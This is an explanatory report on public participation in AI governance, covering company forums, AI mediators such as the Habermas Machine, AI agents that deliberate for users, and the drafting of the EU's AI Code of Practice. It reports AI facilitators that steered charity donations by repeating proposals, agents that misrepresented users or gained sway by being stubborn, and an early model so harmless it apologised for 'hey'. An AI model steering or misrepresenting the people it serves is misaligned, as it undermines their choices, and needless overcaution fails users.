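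OpenAI also kept up its links with people outside the company who worked on such methods. It hosted an event where the Collective Intelligence Project announced the winners of a competition for uses of public opinion data. OpenAI names Audrey Tang among the judges, alongside one of its own researchers and the head of the Mozilla Foundation.

### Global Dialogues

The data came from Global Dialogues, a programme run by the Collective Intelligence Project. The organisation collects answers about AI from thousands of people in more than 70 countries and publishes them for anyone to use (Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues Challenge* describes the 2025 competition). It repeats the exercise so researchers can follow how opinion changes as people gain experience with AI.

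A company that runs its own forum can choose which results to emphasise. Open data makes that harder, because a journalist or a rival can compare the company's rules with what people said they wanted. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* also invites AI companies, governments and campaign groups to submit questions, and one of its aims is to inform specific decisions about AI development. A company still decides whether to use the answers, but other organisations can ask questions that it would have avoided.

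One round dealt with AI agents and ran alongside the six companies' forum. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* argues for gathering public views quickly, since companies are already releasing agents and so deciding how much freedom the agents have. The organisation's review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, raises the larger worry that "private defaults become global rules". For example, if nobody asks users in Lagos whether an agent should need permission before it spends money, they will live with the setting that a product team in California chose.

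The project is not fully independent of AI companies. It worked with Anthropic on the constitution experiment, advised the industry forum and announced its competition winners at OpenAI. These partnerships give it access to the people who build the models, but also a reason to stay on good terms with companies whose use of public input it might need to criticise.

### Who chooses the question and who must answer

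Critics of company-run participation can object first to the questions. Meta's 2024 participants considered how AI agents should provide proactive, personalised experiences, which assumed that they should. Adding "if at all", much as the 2026 Global Assembly's question did, would have let participants reject the idea. None of the main questions in Meta's AI forums was whether the company should delay a product or wait for an outside safety test.

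The constitution experiment was similarly limited. Participants could say how a chatbot should answer, but not who should be allowed to use it or whether Anthropic should build a more powerful one. Huang and colleagues admit that their method does not cover decisions about a company's organisation or governance, and that it could do harm by distracting people from those decisions. A company can sincerely let the public decide how polite its model should be and still keep every commercially important decision for itself.

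The companies can also disregard the answers they get. Neither Meta's forums nor Anthropic's interviews came with a promise comparable to Macron's. These exercises count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, even where the participants deliberated well.

The best argument for company-run input is that the companies can act on it directly. A parliament can order a company to change a model, but the company's engineers still have to do the work, which is difficult. Anthropic doubted that its team could have trained the public model without close help from the inventors of the training method. Early versions put so much weight on harmlessness that they answered "hey" with an apology. An independent assembly that drafted a constitution on its own could not have discovered this problem.

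Companies can also revise their rules as soon as a model changes, without waiting for a new law. For small matters, such as whether an agent should ask before it sends an email, a few hundred informed people and a willing product team may well be enough.

But the companies' ability to act at once helps the public only if they use it. The clearest results so far are one moderation tool and a small research model, which is not much given that tens of thousands of people took part. A company can also drop a public rule within weeks, as quickly as it can adopt one, when a competitor releases a bolder product.

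AI companies that seek public input start with little public trust. In Anthropic's survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used (Anthropic, 2026). Independent experts were trusted most, at 43%, while the federal government and international bodies each got 20%. Anthropic concluded that those who build AI should not be the only ones to set its direction. People who don't trust companies to make these decisions might still welcome a company's forum, but they would probably want someone else to check what came of it.

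A partial remedy would take a company little time. Before its next forum, Meta could promise to reply to each point of agreement, as Taiwan's government did in the Uber case, and Stanford could publish the replies beside the survey results. Meta could still say no, but it would have to give its reasons in public.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes going further by using the government's buying power. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would study AI for three months and then serve for two years. The council would choose three model constitutions from drafts by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. A federal centre would test how models trained on each constitution behaved. Companies could ignore the council's choice, but would lose access to federal contracts that required it.

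This would divide the work sensibly, since companies and researchers would do most of the drafting and training while citizens made the final choice. A company also could not cancel the consequence of that choice. The process would lose some speed because the constitutions would normally stay in force for two years, although the council could amend them sooner if the federal centre called it back. The council would also represent only Americans. Frazier expects large firms and other customers to prefer models that meet the same standard, so 100 people in the United States, instead of a company's staff, might choose the values of an assistant used in Nairobi.

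## AI systems that mediate between participants or speak for them

Anthropic's AI interviewer spoke to people one at a time. Researchers have also built AI mediators that draft a statement for the whole group and AI representatives that argue on behalf of people who are absent.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind named its mediator, the Habermas Machine, after the German theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on divisive British questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

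The participants, usually five to a group, each spend five minutes writing an opinion in private and don't talk to each other. A language model turns the opinions into perhaps 32 candidate group statements. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the statements. The system then holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings.

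Suppose the question is whether a company must wait for an outside safety test before releasing a new AI system. Under Statement A, the company would not have to wait. Under B, it would wait two weeks for the test, or longer if the system fails. Under C, it would always wait six months.

| Predicted ranking | People |
|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 2 |
| C, then B, then A | 2 |
| B, then A, then C | 1 |

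B would come last in an ordinary vote, because it is only one person's first choice. But three of the five people prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C. The Schulze method, which DeepMind's researchers give as their example voting rule, compares statements in pairs and picks the one that beats all the others. If none does, it compares the strength of chains of victories. Near-copies of a statement can't split its vote under this rule, which is useful when a model writes dozens of variations.

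In the experiments, participants also ranked several of the machine's statements themselves. They then criticized the winner in writing, and the machine used their criticisms to draft new statements, which they ranked again. Finally, they chose between the original winner and the revised one. The procedure took about 15 minutes per question. Because the predicted votes only decided which statements people saw, a wrong prediction could not force a bad compromise on the group, though it could keep them from seeing a good one.

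### What the 2024 experiments found

Tessler and colleagues ran experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, they formed 75 groups and made one member of each the mediator, with some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. This result compares the machine only with motivated amateurs, and only on first drafts, since neither could revise after criticism. The machine's statements were also about 20% longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside readers found them clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

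Criticism improved the statements. In the three main groups of experiments, participants preferred the revised version 64% to 68% of the time. They might simply have valued a text they had worked on, so in another experiment the machine sometimes revised its statement without seeing the criticisms. Participants preferred the revisions that used the criticisms.

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points. Scores rose by about eight points on average after mediation. In a group of five, one person who changes sides to turn a 3–2 split into 4–1 adds 40 points, so the average gain equals about one such change in every five discussions. Groups that only read each other's opinions did not move closer together. But groups converged to a similar degree when a human mediator's statement won,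 so the effect may come from mediation in general rather than from AI.

The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. The machine's first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, which rose to 36% after criticism. Participants still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The team then repeated the exercise with 200 people whom the Sortition Foundation, an organisation that recruits for citizens' assemblies, had chosen to match the British population. The participants discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The sessions used 600 hours of participants' time, a small fraction of the French climate convention's total, but participants heard no experts and spent only about 20 minutes on each question. The machine also doesn't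 check facts, so if everyone in a group misunderstood what a safety test could detect, the group's statement might well repeat the mistake.

### Agreement as a goal

Some critics object to the machine's purpose. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas did not want deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that engineers make political choices when they decide what a mediator should maximise, what data to train it on and how to combine opinions. Tessler and colleagues respond to the first objection by arguing that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. This is reasonable, but the machine still selects statements for the approval they are likely to win. A mediator that merges objections into an agreeable text may give politicians less information than the French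 convention did when it printed dissenting opinions beside a proposal.

*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. DeepMind's researchers partly agree. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that people who never meet have little chance to build the trust and empathy they may need to carry out their agreements.

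Their 2026 paper also proposes mediating among far more than five people. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would draft a statement for each table, then look for common ground among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. Each group would send a text to the next round instead of a person. Everyone could inspect the text at each stage, but no representative would be there to answer questions about it.

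The researchers concede that large groups might end up with short, bland statements. People would also struggle to check whether a statement based on 1,000 opinions included any that the machine had invented. Hélène Landemore's plan for a worldwide deliberation with an AI-mediated first tier would face both problems on a much larger scale.

### Mediators in live discussions

In 2025, another DeepMind team put AI facilitators into live text chats (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*). The team asked 879 people, in groups of three, to discuss for five minutes how to divide money among charities. It donated $7,200 according to the answers, giving more weight to groups that agreed. In the larger of two studies, each group had one discussion without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised, and one with an AI that stepped in when, for example,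 people agreed without giving reasons.

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, perhaps because most groups agreed closely without help. Participants still preferred discussions with a facilitator, and many said it made the conversation more inclusive, but the transcripts show that speaking turns were about as unequal as before. In the smaller study, the facilitator based on GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words per discussion, while the three people wrote about 100 between them.

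The facilitators also affected where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less when the more active facilitator was present, and 3.8 points less when the summariser was. The transcripts suggest that the AI systems made unusual proposals seem more important by repeating them. The team had not planned this analysis, but chance is unlikely to explain so clear a difference. A human chair might have had the same effect, but the study did not include one. The study does show that participants' satisfaction is a poor test of a mediator, because they trusted the process more in the discussions where the facilitator was influencing the result.

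The Habermas Machine's designers looked for political bias and found no sign that slanted statements explained the changes in opinion, but they tested only British participants. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues note that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in other languages or in non-standard English. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that the models also lean towards Western cultural values. In a worldwide process, a mediator might therefore correctly judge which compromise a London lawyer would accept but misjudge what a farmer in Bihar would accept. Participants could check and correct the predictions, but that would take up some of the time the machine had saved.

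*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 people in which an AI system passed on messages from members who disagreed with a more powerful majority. These members took part more, but felt less safe and less satisfied. When the AI put forward counterarguments of its own, the discussion was more balanced and people were more satisfied. The researchers conclude that designers must make sure the rest of the group acknowledges what the minority contributes.

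### Relations between participants in Camden

The British think tank Demos has tried to keep people talking to each other while using technology to reduce the cost. It held the first trial of its €1 million project, Waves, in the London borough of Camden. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care. The organisers then randomly selected 41 of them, balanced to reflect the borough, to discuss the subject in three online sessions. They planned to take the group's ideas back to the wider public and then return to the group for conclusions.

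In the three sessions described in Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, participants could see each other at the start but held part of the discussion by audio alone. The organisers thought this might make shy people more willing to speak, but it did not seem to help much. Several participants said they would have preferred to see each other, and the organisers concluded that the earlier video was crucial because it helped people remember who was talking.

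For part of the time, the small groups had no human facilitator, and software prompted people who had not spoken. Some groups sat in silence at first but improved with practice. When the organisers mixed up the tables, people took ideas from their old groups to the new ones without being asked. Participants in the Habermas Machine could not do this because their conversations were separate. Between 83% and 93% of participants said they had opportunities to share their views. But one recalled two people who hardly spoke and seemed nervous, and several found even 10 to 15 minutes without a facilitator too long.

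Demos is reviewing its own project, and the reviewer admits to having been sceptical about doing without facilitators. The account is still useful because it shows where the savings would come from. Software can open any number of virtual rooms at once, but organisers have to pay a facilitator for each one.

### Agents that deliberate for absent people

An AI facilitator still needs people to take part in the discussion, but *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studies a public website where AI agents can take part for them. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It can then join discussions without asking, write opinions, propose group statements and rank those of other agents. The Schulze method picks the winning statement. By May 2026, 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

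Agents that worked from their notes alone tended to write similar opinions. Opinions in the same discussion had an average similarity score of 0.745, where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the comparison is tentative. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. The researchers suspect that the model's own assumptions were replacing the information it had about its user.

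Users can correct anything their agent writes, and a weekly email shows them one of its actions that may misrepresent them. Only 8 of 91 users had revised an opinion, though the others may have been satisfied or may not have checked. Correcting an agent's notes affects only future discussions, so a busy user would still have to find and fix each earlier mistake separately.

Low and colleagues also compared ways of writing the final statement, using AI systems as judges. Statements that stayed close to all the agents' opinions tended to be vague, and those that specified who should do what were harder for everyone to accept. Human assemblies face the same trade-off, as the European panel's calls for safer online spaces show, so delegating the discussion to agents doesn't remove it.

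### Speaking for oneself or through an agent

Researchers at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind asked 746 Americans, balanced by age, sex, race and politics, to compare the experiences of speaking and being represented (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). Each person took part in three processes, in random order, and in each one helped divide a budget among four priorities for AI policy. On cybersecurity, for example, the priorities included securing computer systems and making companies pay when criminals used their AI in attacks.

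- In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents, each playing an invented American.
- In the pluralistic agents process, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then debated with the other four in the participant's place.
- In the single AI process, one AI system interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews with invented people and wrote the budget itself.

People liked speaking for themselves best. They rated direct discussion 7.6 out of 10 at the end, their agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. The researchers treat the distance between direct discussion and the single AI as a gap, and calculate how much of it the agents recovered:

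share recovered = (agents − single AI) / (direct discussion − single AI)

On the satisfaction questionnaire, people rated the agents 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI, and direct discussion 0.38 above it. Dividing 0.26 by 0.38 gives the 68% that the researchers report. Their 82% figure for fairness comes from a questionnaire on whether the procedure was just. The other two measures of satisfaction give lower shares.

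| Measure | Agents above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

The percentages don't mean that 68% of people were satisfied, or that agents made the right choice 82% of the time. They also depend on the single AI used as the baseline, and a worse one would have made the agents look better. The difference in fairness between agents and direct discussion was small enough to be due to chance.

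A bigger limitation is that participants in the "direct discussion" talked with bots. Some found it hard to keep up, which may have made using an agent more attractive. When Anthis and colleagues asked people to imagine a discussion with other humans, preferences split evenly between that and using an agent. The study therefore cannot show how much of an ordinary citizens' assembly an agent could replace.

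Participants mostly thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one felt that theirs "was steamrolled". They changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after debating in person and 13.9 points after sending an agent. Some of this movement may be because people answer inconsistently when they fill in the same form twice. Still, the small difference suggests that people can learn something from an interview and a result, even if they miss the debate.

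### How agents gain influence

Before recruiting people, Anthis and colleagues tested the AI representatives on personas, invented people whose life stories an AI model had written to match the American population. In 1,000 discussions of rules for groups of AI agents, the representatives agreed as early as the procedure allowed. The researchers therefore switched to budgets, in which more money for one priority means less for another.

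They then ran 5,947 simulated budget discussions and randomly varied the agents' instructions. Agents gained influence when their personas included instructions to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. They also gained influence when they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 instead of one of the four other models. Whether an agent argued from logic or from personal stories made no significant difference.

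The researchers measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what the persona had wanted. If a persona wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and the group gave each priority 25, the differences would add up to 40. The match would be 100 minus half of that total, or 80 out of 100.

In a further 6,000 discussions, which used only Google's Gemini models, personas' wishes scored an average of 75 points for how well they matched their own group's budget, and 69 points for how well they matched the budgets of groups they had no part in. Having an agent in the discussion therefore raised the match by about six points. Each additional ten words per message added 0.36 points, so an agent that wrote 100 words instead of five would gain about 3.4 points. An agent that was as uncooperative as the researchers allowed would gain about 3.1 points over one that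 was as cooperative as they allowed. Either change in behavior could thus matter about half as much as having an agent at all.

People who knew this would have good reason to send a long-winded, stubborn agent, but if everybody did, nobody would gain and the discussions would get worse. Human assemblies have long-winded and stubborn members too, but a facilitator can interrupt them, and they may be too embarrassed to go on. Organisers could limit message length, rotate the speaking order and give everyone the same model. These rules would be easier to enforce on software than on people.

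### Simulated citizens

The personas did not correspond to real people. Anthis and colleagues used them to test their method, not to forecast what real people would do. Other researchers hope to build "digital twins", models that predict what a particular person or population would say. If they succeed, a government could consult a simulated public in an afternoon, without recruiting any participants.

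The case for simulating participants with AI is strongest when the alternative is to ask nobody. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which AI representatives predicted individuals' policy choices better than political orientation did. Low and colleagues accept that simulations may help test a proposal before people see it. For example, an assembly's organisers could use them to find confusing passages in a briefing.

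Low and colleagues object to using AI models as representatives because the people a model imitates cannot see or correct what it attributes to them. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025), Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels also criticise replacing real participation with simulations. A translator in Nairobi might never learn that a model had accepted an AI release on her behalf, so she could not complain that it had misunderstood her work.

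Accuracy would not fully answer this objection, since even a good model can only predict a change of mind that the person has not yet had. Simulated debate may not solve this problem, because in another study that Anthis and colleagues cite, agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own tendencies as they argued. Even a perfect prediction of someone's vote would also not give that person any power to refuse.

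An agent that interviews its user and accepts corrections is better in these respects, but only if the user checks it. Without those checks, it is not very different from a simulation, and Habermolt's users seldom checked their agents.

### What is saved and what is lost

These systems differ in how much time and money they save. The Habermas Machine writes a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes, but participants still have to read and write. Even 15 minutes on one question would take eight billion people two billion hours, though that is far less than they would need to speak in turn in groups of ten. An AI facilitator mainly saves money. Enríquez and colleagues note that each additional participant adds only the cost of some computing, and that the price of computing of a given quality has fallen about tenfold a year. Only AI representatives and simulations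 of participants remove most of the demand on people's time.

It is much less certain whether they also reach a decision of the same quality with less effort. The experiments mostly measured agreement and satisfaction, and a group can agree on a wrong answer and be satisfied with it. Enríquez and colleagues warn that people may prefer validation to challenge, and so rate a poor discussion highly. They would use AI to make information easier to find, but leave citizens to weigh it.

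People who send agents also don't hear the reasons for a compromise. Suppose one person wants a six-month safety test and another wants none, and their agents settle on two weeks. If they had met in person, each might have understood the other's reasons and later defended the result to their neighbours. If they only learn of the result by email, neither has personally conceded anything, and both may reject it. Lafont's objection to blind deference would then apply even to the participants.

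This loss matters less for small or technical questions that few people would spend an evening discussing. Anthis and colleagues point out that agents could also consider confidential information that a company would not show to the public. The people they represented would then have even less chance to check the agents' reasoning. For a decision as contested as the release of a frontier AI system, researchers would need to compare agents with groups of people who talk to each other, and ask both sets of participants some months later whether they still accept the result.

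## The EU's Code of Practice and governments' calls for comment

The statements and budgets that AI mediators and agents produced in these experiments were not binding. In 2024, the European Union invited about 1,000 people to help write a document with more legal weight, a Code of Practice that AI companies could follow to show they were complying with the EU's AI Act. The drafters had nine months. When the governments of the United States, Colombia and Australia prepared their own AI policies, they asked less of the public, mainly written comments.

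### What the Code is for

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. All these providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

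The Code explains in more detail how to meet these duties. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties and prove its compliance another way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission also promised to focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. A company that planned to sign therefore had a strong interest in the exact wording.

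### How the drafting worked

The AI Office, the Commission department in charge of the process, invited AI companies, other businesses, civil society groups, copyright holders, academics and independent experts to apply by 25 August 2024. The stakeholder process had no seats for randomly chosen citizens. In its call, the European Commission (2024) wrote that the nine-month timetable required an "efficient and streamlined" process.

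Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting in September. Participants could join any of four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on identifying and reducing risks. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the text. The European Commission (2024) said beforehand that participants could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks, and that the chairs would combine the comments. The French convention's members, by contrast, voted on their own proposals.

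The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which the chairs published on 14 November, drew on nearly 430 written submissions from industry, universities and civil society. Comments were due two weeks later, and the second draft followed on 19 December, only three weeks after that deadline. The chairs warned in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that feedback they had included might still be dropped from the final version, so participants whose suggestions had been accepted had to keep defending them.

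The Commission had planned to finish the Code in April 2025, before the legal deadline of 2 May. But in March the chairs wrote in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they needed "additional time for consultation and deliberation". The Commission published the final Code on 10 July, ten weeks after the legal deadline and 23 days before the duties took effect. The delay gave companies little time to prepare, but it probably did little harm because the AI Office could not enforce the duties until August 2026.

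### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The drafters had to decide which systemic risks every signatory with an advanced model must examine. The first draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination alongside risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, according to Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The digital rights group CDT (2024) objected to the words "large-scale" and wanted a broader description.

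In the second draft, the chairs separated risks that companies had to assess from additional ones they could merely consider, and discrimination was still in the mandatory group. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a Corporate Europe Observatory investigation based on interviews and confidential lobby papers, reports that Google and Microsoft then asked in identical wording for it to become optional. In the third draft, the chairs moved it to the optional list. A company had to examine discrimination further only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

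The chairs explained that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, dealt with these risks better. It was reasonable to avoid duplicate rules, which cost companies money without adding protection. But CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) identifies gaps in the other laws. Most of the Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, and the firm that builds such a system often cannot remove a bias from the model inside it. Suppose a recruitment agency buys access to a model that rates applicants lower when they write in a certain dialect. The agency can test its own software, but it can't retrain the model. The EU's rules for online platforms don't fill the gap either, because they require risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly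 users in the EU.

CDT also argued that discrimination met the chairs' own test. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones but could be more prejudiced against it. If so, discrimination can grow with a model's capabilities.

Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, one of its lead negotiators, wrote to the Commission expressing "grave concern" about the drafts, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). In 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), civil society participants protested that the third draft had also made protections against child sexual abuse material voluntary.

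In the third draft, the companies thus got what they had asked for on discrimination. Their lobbying may not have caused the change, because the chairs gave a legal reason for it. The identical wording suggests that Google and Microsoft had coordinated, though both could have copied it from a trade association. But the same draft also strengthened the requirement for independent outside assessments of advanced models, which CDT welcomed and parts of the industry had resisted. CCIA Europe, a lobby group for large technology companies, still called the final Code "overly prescriptive and disproportionate" and said the copyright section had become worse (Agence Europe).

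Civil society later regained some of what it had lost. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that when enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission listed threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, though the list does not name discrimination separately. The Code's final safety chapter also mentions interviews, surveys and community consultation as ways to study a model's effects on people, including vulnerable groups, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. If companies use these methods, people harmed by a model could at least describe the harm to its developer.

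### Who could talk to the chairs

Model providers had separate workshops with the chairs, as well as the meetings open to everyone. The Commission announced this from the start, explaining that the Code was mainly addressed to them. The Act itself also treats providers differently. In the passage that MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* quotes, the AI Office may invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society and others "may support the process".

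Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, published their complaint about the process in April 2025. They found that 15 of the companies on the reported list for the provider workshops, nearly half, were American. The roughly 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to insiders, never received the minutes the Commission had promised.

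For the larger meetings, civil society participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool, where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, and could respond to speakers only with emojis. This was even more restrictive than Polis, where people can add statements as they go. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants but never got one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies.

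Short deadlines made this worse for small organisations. Participants sometimes had to request a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion. Many groups relied on one or two people to follow the whole process, while a large company could divide the work among a policy team. The chairs held a workshop for civil society only after the third draft, and one participant said the chairs told attendees that only minor changes were still possible.

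The Commission denied any "structural favouring". *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes its spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". This is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops in the Commission's own plan. The Commission could have made a better case by defending the difference openly, since the chairs needed to know whether engineers could carry out a proposed test. Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. This was true, but developers in small workshops could speak to the chairs, while campaigners in crowded online meetings usually could not.

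The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft, and another, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. A professor of public management whom the groups consulted said such ties were legal and not automatically a conflict of interest, but could be a problem from a democratic point of view. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions.

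In late June, shortly before the Code was published, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) repeated the accusation that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access.

Companies would have had more power than civil society groups even with equal speaking time, because the Code was voluntary. The drafters knew the Code would lose much of its value if Google refused to sign. Civil society groups could make no similar threat. When Reporters Without Borders walked out, the drafting continued. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would be even weaker without them, although one representative worried that their presence let the Commission "rubber stamp" the result.

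### Who signed and where the Code stands

The Commission announced the first 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI, as Kroet (2025) reports. Meta refused to sign, saying Europe was "heading down the wrong path" on AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. No Chinese company was on the list, according to TechInformed. The Commission's list later grew to 28 names and then shrank to 21, not counting xAI. None of the eight that disappeared was a major developer, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI remained.

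The AI Office gained the power to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Some concerned the safety of advanced models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers that the office expects providers to have signed the Code by now or to meet its three chapters another way. The Code is therefore becoming the standard even for companies that rejected it, so the arguments over its wording matter more than its voluntary status suggests.

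Officials and companies are still working out what parts of the Code mean. A European Commission study, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), deals only with the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. In February, the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry after a member of the European Parliament complained that the Code excused companies from keeping some of the energy-use data that the Act requires (Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026)).

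Signatories discuss such questions with the AI Office in a permanent taskforce. At its fourth meeting, in July 2026, the office explained how companies should take account of the way people use a model after its release, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). Civil society groups took part, though unequally, in writing the Code, but only the office and the signatories belong to the taskforce. Outsiders can report a breach through the AI Office's new complaint and whistleblower tools, but these don't let them influence how the office interprets a rule.

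### Calls for comment in three countries

Most governments that want the public's views on AI publish a document and wait for replies, rather than organising working groups. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three such consultations.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Openly released AI models | National AI roadmap | Safe and responsible AI |
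| Open for comment | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510, of which 447 public |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academia, 58% | Individuals, 36% |
| Companies or private sector | 9% | 25% | 24% |
| Government's next document | After about 4 months | After 6 days | After about 5½ months |

The shares for Australia are based on the public submissions. Colombia's form sorted people by the sector they worked in, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others. A professor who wrote as a private citizen would probably have counted as academia.

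In the United States, a Commerce Department agency asked for public comment on whether developers should make the weights of powerful models public. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Officials announced the call in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the government's official journal. They listed nine questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Three-quarters of the respondents were individuals, but Aaronson and Moreno consider them mostly insiders with a stake in the dispute over open models. About a third of the individuals were anonymous, which makes that judgement hard to check.

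Colombia's science ministry gave people nine days to comment on its draft roadmap. It had released the draft two days before the consultation but did not attach it to the call, and one respondent complained of trouble finding it. The ministry announced the call on its website and social media, where one post appeared only five days before the deadline.

Australia's government made the most effort. It kept the consultation open for two months, published background material and held a virtual town hall with 345 participants. Another 204 people attended 11 roundtables. The timing may also have helped, because during the same period a public inquiry reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

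Even so, roughly one Australian in 50,000 sent a submission, compared with about one person in 700,000 in Colombia and about one in a million in the United States.

#### What the comments changed

Aaronson and Moreno looked for signs that the comments had influenced what the governments published afterwards. The American agency said it had listened to concerns, but its report did not show how the comments had affected its conclusions. Colombia's government claimed that comments had "improved" its roadmap, yet the final version had the same structure and content as the draft and did not mark any changes. When asked about this, the ministry said its technical team had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones. Officials could have read all 73 responses in six days, but they had little time to rethink the roadmap.

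Australia's interim response linked public concerns to particular measures and cited individual submissions, including one from an anonymous person. After calls for specialised oversight, the government set up a temporary expert group, which advised on safeguards until September 2024.

The study nevertheless concludes that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, which explained its response to the main points, as Taiwan's government had promised to do in the Uber case. Still, ministers may have wanted an expert group anyway, and only a comparison with their earlier plans could show whether the submissions made a difference. The method could also miss changes that officials didn't mention. The study therefore provides better evidence of whether governments explained their decisions than of whether the submissions changed those decisions.

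### Why open calls favour the organised

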